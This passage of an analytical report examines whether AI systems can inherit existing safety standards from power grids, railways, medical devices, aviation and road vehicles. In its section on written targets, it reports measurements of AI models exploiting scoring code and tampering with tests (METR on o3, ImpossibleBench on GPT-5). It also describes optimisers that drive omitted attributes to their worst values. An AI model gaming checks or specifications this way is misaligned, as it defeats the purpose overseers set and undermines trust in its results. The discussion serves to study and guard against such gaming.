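|---|---|---|---|
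| Not at all | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 8 | 4 MW |
| To minimise hours | 0, 0, 3, 4, 4, 3, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 MW |
| To minimise depth | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 8 | 2 MW |
| As soon as the shortage starts | 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5 | 4 MW |

The last three all leave 14 MWh unserved. An AI that minimises LOLE would choose the second row, because the shallowest hours take the least energy to eliminate. *The integration of variable generation and storage into electricity capacity markets* (Zachary, Wilson and Dent, 2019) argues that reducing the greatest depth would be at least as good a use of the battery, even though it might not reduce LOLE at all. The AI would be eliminating the least harmful hours, because operators can often manage a modest shortfall without serious harm, for instance by lowering the voltage, but damage becomes harder to avoid as the shortfall deepens.

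ESIG also reports a simulation of a future Texas grid in which researchers changed only how batteries were scheduled, using ordinary rules and no advanced AI. Unserved energy was 725 MWh a year under every schedule, but the hours of shortfall ranged from 0.23 to 0.56 a year and the deepest shortfall from 4.3 to 9.0 gigawatts. The schedule with the lowest LOLE, 0.08 days a year, had the deepest shortfall. The one with the shallowest shortfalls had an LOLE of 0.11, so it would fail the limit of one day in ten years.

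Replacing LOLE with expected unserved energy would not solve the problem, because unserved energy is the same for all the Texas schedules, so a limit on it could not tell them apart. *Minimising Unserved Energy Using Heterogeneous Storage Units* (2018) does consider unserved energy the better measure, and describes a policy adopted that year that uses it to calculate how much capacity a battery counts for.

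### Goodhart's law and omitted attributes

LOLE used to be more informative. According to ESIG, most shortfalls were once similar, so planners who knew how often they occurred could also estimate the unserved energy. That relationship has weakened as grids have come to rely more on batteries and other sources with limited energy.

An AI that optimises against an inherited standard can make it a less reliable measure of harm. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues apply this to safety specifications. A proxy for harm may match people's judgements in normal situations but stop matching them when an AI optimises for it, so a specification for an AI that plans well may have to be highly accurate.

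Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI a goal that mentions only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible value. The paper proves that if the AI optimises until the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest value. If one were any higher, the AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to improve something in its goal.

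The person may still be better off overall if the gains outweigh the losses. A second theorem gives conditions that rule this out. For any level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, optimising any incomplete goal eventually leaves the person below any given level of utility, provided that an attribute the goal omits can fall far enough.

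The first theorem fits the grid example well. The goal covers cost and the limit covers hours of shortfall, but neither restricts depth, so depth goes to its worst available value of 5,000 MW. The second theorem fits less well, because a shortfall cannot be deeper than total demand. Both theorems also assume that the attributes compete. If a new power line reduced costs and made shortfalls shallower, an AI that considered only cost would still build it.

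### The unwritten part of a standard

Economists have long studied a similar problem with contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that nobody can write a contract that covers every situation. The parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and a court cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 doesn't mention what happens if the peas are rotten.

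Such contracts work because law and custom supply the missing terms. Suppose a worker earns a fee for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the worker walks around it because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot whose reward depends only on moving the boxes knocks the vase over.

A reliability standard also comes with unstated expectations that operators will use the supply they have, rotate power cuts among neighbourhoods and ask for help before a shortage becomes severe. Some of these duties appear in other rules, while others are only professional habits. A developer can copy the rules into the specification, but somebody has to identify the habits before they can be included.

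Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on research on pay. If schools pay teachers according to test scores, teachers may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can work better, even though the scores are easy to count. This suggests that a large reward for reducing shortfall hours could lead a grid AI to do more damage than a small one would, if the specification doesn't cover the depth of shortfalls. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that can consult human norms to fill the gaps, but they think writing all those norms into the AI is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

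### Measurements of AI systems exploiting written targets

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported how often OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, met a written target in a way that defeated its purpose. The model exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30 percent) at a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7 percent) at a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that the model could see the full scoring code in the first set but usually not in the second.

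*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time on one version made from real software projects.

These rates do not apply to a narrow verified controller. The models in both studies could write arbitrary code, and they sometimes tampered with the tests. A controller that outputs only battery charging rates cannot alter its verifier, but it can still exploit a gap in the specification, as the Texas schedules did. The studies are more relevant when a general-purpose AI designs the controller, because the AI could read the whole specification and look for the cheapest design that passes.

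### When the limit becomes the operating point

An AI can also make a system less safe without exploiting any gap in the standard. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, an attribute left out of the goal falls to its lowest possible value, which is the threshold when a specification sets one. If extra reliability costs money and doesn't advance the AI's goal, the AI will reduce reliability to the threshold.

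People often stay well inside their limits:

- Before the winter of 2024–25, Britain's system operator forecast an LOLE below 0.1 hours, against a limit of 3. An AI that used the full allowance would cause at least 30 times as many hours of shortfall.
- In the study of 12,853 chest-pain visits, the doctors' miss rate was about a fifth of the guideline's limit. Using the full limit would have meant about 129 serious cardiac events instead of 25.

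These are only two examples, and people don't always keep a margin. PJM's December 2025 auction, for instance, fell short of its own requirement. Using up the margin isn't always wrong either. Britain derived its limit from costs and benefits, so an AI that moved the grid from 0.1 hours towards 3 would be following the regulator's reasoning, as long as the shortfalls stayed shallow enough for the calculation to hold. But an AI that settled at IEC's upper limit on tolerable risk would breach the duty to keep reducing the risk.

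A good safety record may also depend on the margin between actual performance and the standard. ESIG quotes an explanation that the one-day-in-ten-years standard has lasted because customers "rarely complain" about the reliability they receive. If that reliability was better than the standard required, their satisfaction is weak evidence that they would accept the standard itself. Similarly, the FAA argues that aircraft designed under its guidance have proved safe, but this is weak evidence that its limits are safe if many of those aircraft were well inside them.

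The margin also protects against errors in the world model. Suppose the model underestimates shortfalls by half. A grid with a calculated LOLE of 0.1 hours would really have 0.2, well within the British limit of 3 hours, but a grid that an AI has tuned to exactly 3 hours would really have 6. Optimisation may even select for such errors, since a policy can look cheap and safe only because the model is wrong about it.

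### Possible remedies

Dalrymple and colleagues want a safety specification that an AI can satisfy completely, so that there is no pressure to optimise it further. An LOLE limit works this way, since an AI gains nothing by going from 3 hours to 2. But the separate goal of minimising cost still gives the AI a reason to keep optimising. A developer could bound that goal too, by giving the AI a budget and no reward for spending less. If the budget covered the £7.2 million of imports, the AI would have no reason to leave 5,000 MW unserved, but it would have no reason to prefer the imports either. The developer would still need a rule for choosing among acceptable policies, such as staying close to what human operators have done.

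Setting several limits at once would close the known gaps. ESIG recommends this for planning, and 75 percent of the specialists and other interested parties in its informal poll preferred it to a single measure. Texas already combines three limits, but an AI could exploit the details. The Texas Administrative Code sets the 12-hour limit on the duration of events "with a 1.00 percent exceedance tolerance". If that means 1 percent of events may exceed the limit, and events occur once in ten years, the duration limit permits a blackout of any length once in 1,000 years.

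Adding limits also requires a more detailed world model. *Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage* (Hanser, 2026) shows that once a grid relies on batteries, planners assessing any given hour need to know how much energy is left in the batteries as well as that hour's supply and demand. Because the remaining energy depends on what happened in earlier hours, a verifier has to follow whole sequences of weather, demand and AI decisions. Each new limit also needs a threshold, which the inherited standard may not provide.

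Restricting what the AI may do is easier to verify. For the grid example, a developer could add this rule:

G ( if demand exceeds supply, the AI uses every available source )

This rule excludes the policy that imports nothing. But when applied to the battery, it forces the AI to discharge as soon as the shortage begins (the last row of the battery table). The battery is empty before the worst hours, and the shortfall still reaches 4 MW. A developer could allow the AI to save energy for a deeper shortfall later, but then the rule would depend on a forecast and be harder to check.

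Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a broader restriction, under which the AI must leave unchanged every attribute that its goal doesn't mention. This works in their model because any improvement in the goal is then a real improvement for the person. They acknowledge that the restriction is hard to apply when the list of attributes is long and partly unknown. A grid AI cannot keep everything else unchanged, since using a battery in one hour changes the charge available in the next.

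The remaining option is for people to review the AI's decisions and revise its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can produce steady improvement if the goal always covers the attributes people currently care about most, the AI doesn't sacrifice other attributes for nothing, and it changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the goal. If the AI can be arbitrarily wasteful, the only safe choice in their model is to switch it off immediately.

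Annual planning could meet the condition on speed, but a controller that acts every second could not. Reviewers also need a way to find the cases that deserve attention, because the policy that imports nothing passes its proof and a review of failed proofs would miss it. They could instead examine every case where the AI leaves supply unused during a shortage or departs sharply from what operators have done before. The world model should then include reviewers who respond late or make mistakes, or the proof will rest on the same kind of assumption that Boeing made about pilots.

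## Rules for carrying a standard over to a new kind of system

Most new trains, aircraft and medical devices resemble ones that regulators have already approved, so regulators have procedures for deciding when an earlier safety judgement covers a new system. An AI developer who wants to apply an existing standard can check the AI against the conditions in these procedures, although they were written mostly for conventional technology.

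### Railways: three routes to an acceptable risk

Anyone who makes a significant change to a railway in the European Union must assess the risk by a common method. The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which the Commission amended in 2015. For each hazard, the company making the change can choose among three routes:

- **Codes of practice.** The company follows written rules that control the hazard. The railway industry must widely recognise these rules, or the company must justify them to an independent assessor.
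- **A reference system.** The company compares the new system with an existing one whose accepted level of safety serves as the yardstick.
- **Explicit risk estimation.** The company estimates how often the hazard will cause harm and how severe the harm will be, then compares the result with criteria based on EU or national law.

If a code of practice or a reference system covers a hazard, the risk from that hazard counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis. The company then adopts the whole earlier judgement, not just a number.

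A reference system must meet four conditions. Suppose a metro operator wants to replace a conventional automatic train controller with a neural network that sets the speed and applies the brakes.

| The reference system must | The old controller as a reference for the network |
|---|---|
| Have proved acceptably safe in use, and still qualify for approval today | Qualifies if it has a good record and meets current rules |
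| Have similar functions and interfaces | Qualifies if the network uses the same inputs and commands, but probably not if the network reads signals through a camera |
| Operate under similar conditions | Qualifies on the same line with a similar timetable |
| Work in a similar environment | Qualifies on the same line, but not if it ran only in tunnels and the network will also run outdoors |

None of the four conditions mentions the technology inside the controller, so read literally, they mean the old controller could serve as the reference for a neural network. But the company must show that the new system is at least as safe if it deviates from the reference, using another reference system or one of the other two routes. An assessor would have good reason to treat the change from hand-written rules to learned weights as a deviation.

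If no other reference system or code of practice fits, the developer has to estimate the risk explicitly. For electronic systems, the regulation sets a target of at most one failure in a billion operating hours if the failure could directly cause an accident that typically affects many people and causes multiple deaths. The target is one failure in 10 million hours if the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one. These targets match aviation's limits for catastrophic and hazardous failure conditions and are just as hard to demonstrate for a learned controller.

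The European Commission also requires the company to use recognised quality processes to control systematic failures, which include a neural network's mistakes, so a calculated failure rate is not enough.

The regulation excludes human operators and their actions from its definition of a technical system, so its numerical targets do not apply to a driver who misjudges a signal. If an AI replaces the driver, the same misjudgement becomes a failure of a technical function, and the rate of such failures may have to meet the one-in-a-billion target. The regulation allows a less demanding target if the company can show that the existing level of safety would be maintained, but that requires evidence of how safely people drive trains.

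To decide whether a change is significant enough to need this process, the company considers its novelty and complexity, the worst credible consequence of a failure, and whether anyone could monitor or reverse the change. It must also count recent changes that were too small to be significant on their own. That rule suits AI because a developer who retrains a model every month could otherwise present each update as minor.

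### At least as safe overall

French law on metros, trams and similar transport has long used a principle called *globalement au moins équivalent*, or "overall at least equivalent". A new system must be at least as safe overall as existing systems that provide a comparable service. If R is the total expected harm, the requirement is:

R(new) ≤ R(reference)

This resembles a limit on added risk, with the existing system as the baseline instead of "doing nothing" and a permitted increase, δ, of zero. Nobody has to state how much harm is acceptable, because the threshold comes from the existing system's record. The threshold also becomes stricter over time if each safer system becomes the baseline for the next.

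The word "overall" allows one risk to rise if another falls. Suppose trains on a line kill an average of four passengers and two people at level crossings per decade, and with an AI driver they would kill one passenger and four people at crossings. Total deaths fall from six to five, so the AI passes, although the risk to people at crossings doubles. It would fail if each hazard were assessed separately. The EU method permits either approach, depending on the criteria in use, so someone has to decide whether making passengers safer can justify more danger to people who are not on the train.

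### Medical devices: substantial equivalence

In the United States, most moderate-risk medical devices, including pulse oximeters, reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ, provided that this does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness and that the evidence shows the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A new kind of device with no suitable predicate can go through a longer review, called De Novo, and then serve as a predicate itself.

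AI developers rely heavily on this procedure. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) counted 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 159 used 510(k) clearance. The median review took 151 days for 510(k) and 372 days for De Novo. The manufacturers cited 141 different devices as their main predicates, and 50 of these did not use AI. An earlier review, *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 originated from devices without AI.

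Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced the predicates of 98 AI devices that help doctors read medical images. In 73 of them, which flag urgent cases or point out possible abnormalities, the function stayed the same along the chain. The other 25 help with diagnosis, and all of them descend from just two devices, one for breast lesions and one for bone fractures. Several changed function along the way:

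- Two breast-cancer detectors cited the bone-fracture detector as their predicate. One of the two, Transpara, then became the most common predicate for later breast-cancer detectors.
- A device that detects a collapsed lung cited a different bone-fracture detector.
- A device that detects coronary artery disease on ultrasound cited one that detects breast lesions on ultrasound.

Youssef and colleagues think that these clearances may fit the FDA's definition of substantial equivalence, but that the devices are far from equivalent in what they diagnose. A patient with a missed wrist fracture will often come back because it still hurts, while a missed tumour can grow for months without symptoms. A miss rate that is tolerable for fractures therefore can't be used to set the threshold for cancer.

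Outsiders also have little information to check a claim of similarity. None of the 98 devices came with published instructions for labelling the training images, and only one developer gave access to its training data. For 56 of the devices, the public summary did not explain how the developer determined the correct answers used to measure accuracy.

So far there is little evidence that these chains have led to harm from AI devices. The 2023 review found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components. But recalls are an incomplete measure, since a hospital may not notice that a device misses slightly more tumours than it should.

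### How a flaw can pass down a chain

Substantial equivalence compares a new device with a predicate, so the device can inherit the predicate's faults as well as its strengths. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that equivalence shows only that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. It cites an estimate that about 4.3 percent of devices name a recalled predicate.

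The ASR, a hip implant in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket, reached the American market this way. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) traced its ancestry to 95 different devices. Rita Redberg, a co-author, said in a 2013 release from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) that some of the earlier devices had been recalled or pulled off the market but still counted as predicates. Surgeons had to replace the ASR unusually often, and an Australian registry showed the problem within nine months. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, quotes the study's conclusion that the procedure had cleared a device "never shown to be safe and effective".

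Surgical meshes, which surgeons use to support weak tissue, have even longer chains. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. The typical mesh cited one predicate, but the full ancestries had a median of 33 devices and an average of seven generations. Almost all the chains led back to six meshes sold before 1976, at a time when manufacturers did not have to prove that a device was safe. Of the 74 meshes with a traceable ancestry, 12 descended from at least one of three meshes recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. Zargar and Carr could not tell whether each descendant had inherited the flaw.

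A chain can also become less safe without any recall. Suppose each comparison is too imprecise to detect a 10 percent increase in risk. After seven generations, the risk could be 1.1⁷ times the original, or almost double, although every device passed its comparison with the one before.

The railway rules give more protection here, because a reference system must still qualify for approval. A developer could also limit drift by comparing every new version of an AI with the original reference, not just with the previous version.

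### Aviation: the test for a conventional system

In its 2024 guidance, the FAA calls an aircraft system "conventional" if its function, the technology that performs it and its intended use are all the same as, or closely similar to, those of approved systems in common use. This test is stricter than the railway conditions because it explicitly covers technology.

The classification affects how much evidence a manufacturer needs. For a very simple and conventional system, engineers may be able to show by judgement, without calculating a probability, that a catastrophic failure condition is extremely improbable. They can rely on the system's backups, the independence of its parts and the record of similar systems. The FAA sometimes allows the same for a complex system, but only if the manufacturer rigorously establishes that it is similar to an earlier system in every relevant respect, including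 how it is installed. The manufacturer must also show that the earlier system complies, which usually requires access to all of its design data. Any other system with a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition needs a detailed safety analysis.

Suppose a manufacturer replaces the software that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind, with a neural network. The function and intended use stay the same, but the technology changes, so the new system is not conventional. Approving one such network would not make the next one conventional, because the earlier system must be in common use. A medical device, by contrast, can rely on a single predicate, and the median predicate in the 2024 sample had been on the market for only 2.2 years.

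A system can be unconventional without being complex. The FAA considers a system complex if people need analytical methods to understand how it works, how it fails or what effects its failures have. It uses windshear prediction as an example of a system with complicated software but simple failures: it can give a false alert, give misleading information or stop predicting. The same list would cover a neural network that predicted windshear. The list makes the hazards easier to identify, but it doesn't show how often each one would occur.

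If a new kind of system lacks the data to validate important assumptions, the manufacturer should make the analysis or the design more conservative. It can relax some of these precautions later if experience in service supports it, for instance by extending the time between inspections. For a neural network, this might mean keeping the older software as a backup until the network has built up its own service record.

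### Road vehicles: careful and competent drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without them. Courts already judge human drivers by a similar standard, but they apply it to a particular piece of driving after it has happened.

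The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, proposes ten draft principles, such as obeying traffic laws, keeping control of the vehicle, anticipating hazards and interacting safely with pedestrians. A few are easy to formalise. A speed limit, for instance, becomes G ( speed ≤ limit ). Others, such as taking "contextually appropriate action" when a hazard appears, leave whoever writes the specification to decide most of what they require.

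The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. Trials in Britain will be too small to show in the near future whether vehicles meet such a target, and collision figures are available only after the government has authorised a vehicle. Roughly 1,600 people a year die on British roads over about 330 billion vehicle miles, or about one death per 200 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than average.

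The department cites research by the American company Waymo, whose driverless cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so that distance is enough to draw a conclusion about them. But it is less than a tenth of the distance needed to draw one about deaths, and the results come from one company's cars on American roads.

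The benchmark itself is also hard to measure, because accident statistics include drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Calculating a rate for careful and competent drivers requires knowing how many of the deaths they cause and how many of the miles they drive:

| Share of miles driven by careful drivers | Share of deaths they cause | Their death rate compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 40 percent | 50 percent |
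| 90 percent | 70 percent | 78 percent |

These shares are invented, but both rows are plausible, and the resulting thresholds differ by more than half. The railway method requires a reference system with a proven record, but the careful and competent driver is closer to an ideal, and nobody has kept a separate record for drivers who match it.

The department instead relies on behaviour. It expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be, as a group, as safe as those drivers. That is plausible for mistakes that people also make, but a self-driving car could pass every behavioural test and still fail in a way no human would, such as mistaking a picture of a cyclist on a van for a real cyclist. The research on collision-avoidance networks similarly found that correct individual pieces of advice did not rule out a collision.

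The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version of the standard for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Engineers could record how real people in that group drive and compare their driving with a machine's.

Under the draft, vehicles should also improve safety for everyone and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, though the draft doesn't define "disproportionate". A car that protected its passengers at the expense of cyclists could therefore fail even if total deaths fell. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned in its response to an earlier consultation that overall comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences.

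By late 2026 the standard therefore had a list of behaviours but no threshold. The consultation closed in September, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expected the final principles to go to Parliament in 2027. A United Nations regulation with a similar standard, that of a "competent and careful human driver", could take effect early that year.

### The EU AI Act and existing product law

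The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to many sectors but does not set a numerical limit on harm in any of them. Developers of high-risk AI must manage its risks until they can judge the remaining risk acceptable, and must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. They still have to rely largely on the law and standards of each sector to determine what is acceptable for a particular product.

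The act connects to sector law in two ways. An AI that is part of a medical device, or is itself one, counts as high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess the product. The AI must then meet the requirements of both the act and medical-device law, and the same assessment can cover both. For aircraft, trains and cars, most of the act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must take the act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under each sector's law.

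The EU amended the act in 2026, before most of these duties took effect. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle*, lists the removal of double regulation among the changes in the political agreement reached that May. The resulting law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes, it also amends the EU's regulations on civil aviation and machinery. The main dates for high-risk AI changed as follows:

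| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under existing safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, neither an AI that helps run a power grid nor one in a medical device has to meet the act's high-risk requirements. Until those requirements apply, the developer's main obligations come from sector law, including its rules on when a new system can rely on the approval of an old one.

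### The conditions that AI most often fails

The railway, medical and aviation procedures have much in common, but they differ on technology and on the status of the earlier system.

| Condition | EU railways | US medical devices | FAA "conventional" systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | Proven in use and still approvable | Legally marketed, in some cases even if since recalled | Approved and in common use |
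| Function | Similar | Same intended use | Same or closely similar |
| Conditions of use | Similar | Part of the intended use | Same or closely similar |
| Technology | Not listed | May differ, with evidence | Same or closely similar |

An AI that takes over an existing task can often meet the conditions on function and use, but it usually fails the condition on technology where a regulator applies one. The differences between the AI and the system it replaces are also hard to identify. An engineer who replaces a steel valve with a titanium one can list the properties that have changed and test each one. Nobody can make such a list for a network with millions of weights, so an assessor cannot easily tell which parts of the old system's record still apply.

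Frequent updates create another problem. Under the railway rules, other assessors are only required to accept an earlier safety assessment if the system will be used under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions, with equivalent criteria for acceptable risk. A retrained network may be a different system even if the conditions are identical. The FDA lets manufacturers seek advance approval for a plan of specified updates, but Almarie and colleagues found such plans for only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024.

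A verifier could help with the comparison. If the old controller and the new network receive the same inputs x and send the same kind of command, the developer could try to prove:

|new(x) − old(x)| ≤ ε, for every x in the operating range

A proof that an AI controller's commands always stay within a margin ε of an approved controller's needs no model of the surroundings, although engineers would need one to decide how small ε must be. If a metro AI's braking commands always stayed within 2 percent of the approved controller's, that controller's safety record would be strong evidence that the AI is safe too. But an operator usually installs an AI because it will sometimes brake differently, perhaps to save energy or run trains closer together, and the old record provides no evidence about those cases.

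## Whether inheriting a standard avoids the value judgement

Even if an AI matches the system it replaces in function, technology and conditions of use, people can still dispute whether the limit on the old system was ever acceptable. The approval procedures for trains, devices and aircraft take as given the regulator's earlier judgement that it was. Whether an AI developer can do the same depends on how the regulator reached that judgement.

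### The case for borrowing

A regulator's limit has a legal authority that a developer's own number lacks. An agency authorized by a legislature adopted it, usually after publishing a draft, and companies and campaigners have had years to challenge it and courts to review it. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare AI with the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries. In those industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable by weighing a technology's benefits against its harms, and companies must show that their products comply. AI companies have mostly governed themselves, with loosely defined limits and responses to exceeding them. Borrowing a regulator's limit would leave the decision about acceptable risk to the kind of body that makes it in other dangerous industries.

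A shared limit also makes rival systems comparable. If two companies sell grid controllers but define a shortfall differently, a buyer can't compare their proofs.

People can also accept a number without agreeing on the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described such cases in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People may agree to protect an endangered species because they think it has a right to exist, want a stable ecosystem or think it might yield a medicine. Britain's limit of three hours of electricity shortfall a year could work the same way. An economist may accept it because it balances two costs, a householder because the lights rarely go out, and a power company because it makes demand for new plants predictable. These people would have to settle their disagreement before a developer could derive a limit from first principles.

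Such an agreement is less useful in new cases. The cost-minimising AI met the three-hour limit but left 5,000 MW of demand unmet instead of importing power. The economist objects because the losses exceed the savings, and the householder objects because far more homes lose power. The power company may not object. Since they never agreed on the reasons for the limit, they have no shared way to decide whether it should apply to the AI.

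### Reading acceptable risk from past behaviour

A standard's long survival is often offered as evidence that the public accepts the risk it allows. The best-known version of this argument dates from 1969, when the American engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, argued that society had found acceptable balances between benefit and risk by trial, error and correction. If so, an analyst can infer what risk people accept from accident records instead of asking them. This method is called revealed preference. Starr drew three tentative results from it:

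- People accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
- The acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit.
- People seem to use the risk of death from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) repeated the analysis with Starr's data and got different exponents. The last column shows how much more risk would be acceptable under each exponent if the benefit doubled.

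| Data | Exponent | Acceptable risk if the benefit doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's conclusion | 3 | 8 times higher |
| Miners' wages, after subtracting basic pay | About 1 | 2 times higher |
| Voluntary activities | 1.8 | 3.5 times higher |
| Involuntary activities | About 6 | 64 times higher |

The figure for involuntary activities rests on only three data points, so moving one could change it greatly. The points were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen concluded that the results were too sensitive to their assumptions. They noted that people who cited Starr's results often left out his caveats.

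Better data would solve only part of the problem, because accident records show how much risk people faced, not whether they accepted it. People respond to the risk they perceive, and a town that lived beside a leaking factory for thirty years may have had poor information about the leak or no alternative to staying.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested the idea by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members generally considered current risks too high, and their ratings showed little systematic relationship between existing risks and benefits. The group was small and unrepresentative, but its answers are hard to reconcile with the assumption that existing risks are the ones people want.

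Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study nearly four decades later and found the ranking of perceived risks almost unchanged. That gives some support to Starr's assumption that attitudes last, but a stable ranking doesn't show that people accept the level of risk.

### Bootstrapping

In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) called the use of historical precedents to guide future decisions "bootstrapping". They wrote the report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which was then deciding how safe reactors should be, and developed it into the 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*. The report compares bootstrapping with relying on professional judgement and with calculating the best choice by formal analysis.

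Existing standards were set in different ways. Watchorn chose one day in ten years by professional judgement, the aviation limit started from the existing accident rate, and Britain calculated its three hours from costs and benefits. A developer who inherits any of these numbers is bootstrapping, however the regulator arrived at it, because the developer's own reason for using the number is that somebody used it before.

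Fischhoff and colleagues' main objection is that people choose between options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits, and never accept a risk on its own. No single number can therefore express the risk a society accepts. Suppose a town tolerates a chemical plant that ruptures 5 times in 100,000 years because the only alternative is to close it. If a new controller could cut that to one rupture in the same period for very little money, the town would have good reason to reject the old limit. A developer who inherits the limit is relying on a comparison that didn't include the new controller.

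The report also warns that looking for an objective method can keep people from noticing the values they are assuming. Every approach favours some interests over others, so choosing one is a political decision. Bootstrapping tends to favour whoever benefits from present arrangements.

Precedent can still be useful. Fischhoff and colleagues recommend coordinating the management of different hazards to build "a legacy of dependable precedents". Their criticism applies to a developer who treats precedent as proof that a risk is acceptable, and less to one who starts from precedent and checks whether the options have changed.

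### Consent and distribution

In *Fallacies of Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson criticises a common argument from precedent, that people should accept a risk because it is smaller than one they already accept. The smaller risk may bring them no benefit, or they may be able to avoid it easily. For example, someone who drives to work every day has not agreed, by doing so, to a smaller risk from a neighbour's fireworks.

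Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) deals with cases where one group bears the risk and another gets the benefit. Suppose a grid AI saves each of 1,000 households £100 a year, but ten households on a weak line suffer extra power cuts that cost each of them £2,000. The total benefit is £100,000 and the total loss is £20,000, so the AI passes a test that compares totals, even though each of the ten households is worse off. Hansson argues that comparing totals ignores each person's basic moral right not to be exposed to risk by others, though he does not treat that right as absolute.

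Requiring everyone's consent would protect the ten households, but it would also let any one person veto a power line or an airport. Hansson instead proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The ten households might accept more power cuts if other people bore comparable risks for their benefit, or if the grid company compensated them and repaired the line quickly.

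An inherited standard may fail this test, because the justification for a risk may depend on arrangements that the number doesn't include. Airline passengers benefit from the flight, investigators look into every crash, and victims' families can claim compensation. A developer who applies the aviation limit to delivery drones copies the probability without these arrangements. People under the drones' flight paths may bear the risk without ever using the service.

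A formal specification can include some of what Hansson asks for, such as a separate limit for each household. It is much harder to express whether the whole system of risk-taking is fair, which depends on taxes, compensation and who lives on the weak line.

### Values inside the technical work

A legitimate threshold would still leave value judgements to the engineers who apply it. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

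The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. A verifier seems to do this, since it calculates a probability and the regulator supplies the limit. But the modeller has to accept many hypotheses to build the world model that the verifier needs.

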